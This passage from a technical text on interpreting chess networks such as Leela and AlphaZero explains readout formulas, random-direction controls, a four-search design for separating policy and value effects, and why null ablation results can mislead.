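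A network can use a concept without that concept affecting every readout. For example, an extra rook can change V greatly without changing the best move, but this doesn't mean that the network ignores material. A better way to avoid choosing a favorable result afterward is to state the claim, layer and readout before the experiment, or to choose them on one set of positions and test them on another. The effect should also be larger than that of control directions and be in the direction expected from the concept. For instance, making the player's king seem less safe should lower V more when the opponent still has a queen, and should favor defensive moves over equally good moves elsewhere.

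A result that meets these conditions supports only the claim it tested. Evidence that king safety affects Leela's policy doesn't show that it affects Leela's play, which has to be tested by running the search. The direction may also represent something close to king safety, so the controls should include a placebo concept.

### Formulas for the readouts

In the formulas below, a prime marks a value measured with the intervention. The value for the player who makes move m, written v(m), is V in the resulting position with its sign reversed.

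| Readout | Formula |
|---|---|
| Change in V | V′ − V |
| Change in V as log-odds | ln((1 + V′) / (1 − V′)) − ln((1 + V) / (1 − V)) |
| Change in value after move m | v′(m) − v(m) |
| Change in the log-odds of move m | ln(P′(m) / (1 − P′(m))) − ln(P(m) / (1 − P(m))) |
| KL divergence between the policies | Σ P(m) · ln(P(m) / P′(m)) |
| Shift in visit shares | Half the sum of the absolute changes in each move's share |
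| Flip rate | Positions where the top move changes / positions tested |

The log-odds version of V treats a draw as half a win and puts V on the same kind of scale as the moves.

Comparing the values after each candidate move shows how much of an intervention's effect is common to all moves and how much changes the differences between them, which could change the choice. Suppose the intervention lowers v from 0.20 to 0.10 after move A and from 0.10 to 0.02 after move B. The average change is −0.09, but A's lead only shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, so most of the effect would cancel when search compares the moves.

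The KL divergence covers the whole policy, so it can be calculated without choosing a correct move, but it doesn't show which moves gained probability. It also grows faster than the other measures as the intervention gets stronger. If the probabilities of two moves change from 60% and 40% to 50% each, the divergence is 0.020. If they change to 40% and 60% instead, the change in log-odds is twice as large, but the divergence is four times as large, at 0.081. The square root of the divergence is roughly proportional to the strength of a small intervention.

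The shift in visit shares is the fraction of visits that went to different moves after the intervention. A study should report flip rates separately for the preferred move and the played move. It should also report how often each move changes between identical runs, because an engine that searches on several processor threads may change its move even when nothing else differs.

### Comparing effects on different scales

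A change of 0.3 in V and a change of 0.4 in a move's log-odds have no natural exchange rate. One solution is to divide each effect by the typical effect of random directions on the same readout:

relative effect = size of the concept direction's effect / typical size of a random direction's effect

The typical size can be the root mean square over many positions and random directions. Suppose a king-safety direction gives these results:

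| Readout | King-safety direction | Random directions | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, as log-odds | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Preferred move's log-odds | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |

Pushing the network along the concept's direction changes the policy more than V in raw terms, but the effect on V differs much more from the effect of pushing in other directions. The policy responds more than V to pushes of this size in any direction.

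The random directions have to match the concept direction in layer, length and arrangement on the board. If the researcher adds the same concept vector to all 64 squares, each control should also add the same random vector to every square. Using a different random vector on each square would make the average of the added vectors about eight times smaller. If the value head averages the squares, this alone would make the concept's effect on V look about eight times larger relative to the control.

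Random directions can also be too weak a control, because real activations rarely vary along many of them. A stricter control is the difference between the activations in two randomly chosen positions, scaled to the same length. Jenner and colleagues also used a demanding standard, comparing the effect of one square with that of the most influential of 61 others. The effect of the first square was about 3.4 times as large (1.88 / 0.55).

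A high relative effect can be small in practice. If random directions hardly change V at all, a concept direction can have a relative effect of 10 and still change V by only 0.01. Researchers should therefore report the raw effects too.

### Four searches

To find out through which head a concept affects the played move, a researcher can run four searches, one for each combination of original or altered policy with original or altered value. The program runs the network with and without the intervention on each position a search reaches, and stores both sets of outputs. Each search uses the same combination at every position, with the policy supplying the priors.

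Let Y be the outcome of interest, such as a move's visit share. The effects are:

policy effect = Y(altered policy, original value) − Y(both original)

value effect = Y(original policy, altered value) − Y(both original)

interaction = Y(both altered) − Y(altered policy, original value) − Y(original policy, altered value) + Y(both original)

The three add up to the total effect of the intervention. The interaction is the part that appears only when both outputs change.

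An intervention with modest effects on both heads might change the priors of moves A and B from 70% and 30% to 40% and 60%, and A's Q from 0.10 higher than B's to 0.05 lower. With c = 1.25 and fixed Qs, Grill and colleagues' formula gives the following visit shares for B.

| Visits | Both original | Policy altered | Value altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 52% | 33% | 64% |
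| 100 | 18% | 40% | 40% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 20% | 60% | 80% |

At 10 visits, changing the policy is enough to make the engine play B, and at 1,000 visits changing the value is enough. At 100 visits, the engine plays B only if both change. A researcher who tests only one visit count could therefore attribute the new move to the policy, the value, or the two together, depending on the count.

The size of the interaction depends on the readout. At 100 visits, the policy and value effects on B's visit share are 22 points each, and the interaction is 7 points. For the move played, the whole effect is interaction, because neither change alone is enough to flip it. In log-odds of the visit share, the interaction is only 0.08 out of a total change of 2.31, so the two effects are nearly additive. Visit shares and their log-odds are better for measuring the routes, while the flip rate shows how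 often the played move changes.

A full experiment could go as follows:

1. Find the concept direction without optimising either output, for instance from matched positions that differ in the concept.
2. Choose test positions without looking at how either head responds to the intervention.
3. Measure V, the policy and the value after each candidate move, with and without the intervention.
4. Run the four searches at several budgets, and record the visits and Q of each root move.
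5. Repeat the measurements with random directions and a placebo concept.

The two mixed searches need both versions of the network's output, so they take about twice as much computation as ordinary searches unless the program can reuse stored results. Smart pruning should be off. For a concept such as White's king safety, the direction has to keep referring to White's king when the side to move changes.

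Sandmann and colleagues tested Leela with its policy taken from the next-to-last layer. Their test corresponds to the two of the four searches that use the original value. The other two would have added nothing, because changing the policy in this way didn't affect V. Steering the trunk can affect both heads, so testing it requires all four searches.

The policy effect includes any change in Q caused by search exploring different replies. The four searches therefore show which head the concept acted through, but not whether it changed the move through the exploration bonus or through Q. The recorded Q values help distinguish these two routes. Similarly, the value effect includes any change to the placeholder values of untried moves.

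The same four versions of the engine can also play matches, but measuring an interaction from game results takes many games. The estimate combines four noisy scores, so its margin of error is twice that of a single score. Under the same assumptions as before, a margin of one percentage point would take about 19,000 games for each version.

### What a null result leaves open

If an intervention has no effect on one head, the other head may still use the concept. The unaffected head may also depend on the concept in a way that the intervention didn't change.

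Ablating a concept may have no effect because the network has a backup pathway. Suppose two parts of the network, a and b, both detect a threat to the king, and a later layer computes min(1, a + b). When both are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the result at 1, while setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Steering can reveal such a dependence when ablation doesn't, since changing a from 1 to −1 also lowers the result to 0.

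Cruz notes that patching can miss indirect effects spread over several components. In Cruz's study, when the player's own moves ended on other squares, patching the squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect, even though probes found information about those replies. The network may not use the information, or it may use it through routes that patching one square doesn't interrupt.

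The intervention may also be in too late a layer to show that the concept is used. McGrath and colleagues found that, in well-trained networks, probes predicted the scores for threats and material imbalance best from an early layer and much less well from later ones. They suggest that the network may use this information in intermediate steps and then discard it, or encode it in a more complex form. Ablating a threat direction in the last layer could then leave both heads' outputs unchanged, even if earlier layers had used information about threats to compute something that both heads need.

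An average can also hide an effect that occurs in only some positions. Cruz found that patching one attention head lowered the solution's log-odds by 0.73 on average in three-move puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. No head had a strong effect when the opponent's reply went to a different square. If a test set contained mostly puzzles of the second kind, the average effect could be small enough to make the head look unimportant.

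### What V shows about the engine's aim

V predicts the result of the game under the network's own kind of play. If a concept lowers V, the predicted result is worse when the concept is present, but whether the engine avoids the concept also depends on the rule that turns values into moves. Grupen and colleagues had a trained program play the moves that its search ranked lowest, which made it play badly without changing its value head.

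Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's loss function rewards accurate predictions of the outcome and has no explicit term for winning. The incentive to find the best move comes from the way search explores and selects moves. The loss also has no term for winning quickly, which may be why AlphaZero sometimes chooses slow wins.

The forecast also assumes an opponent of equal strength. In one endgame from the study, AlphaZero, playing Black, chose a pawn move that forces a draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves would have been harder for White to defend against, at no risk to Black. Against perfect play, all of these moves draw, so AlphaZero had no reason to prefer the moves that were harder to defend against. A concept such as "difficult for the opponent to defend" could therefore have almost no effect on V and still matter for winning against weaker players.
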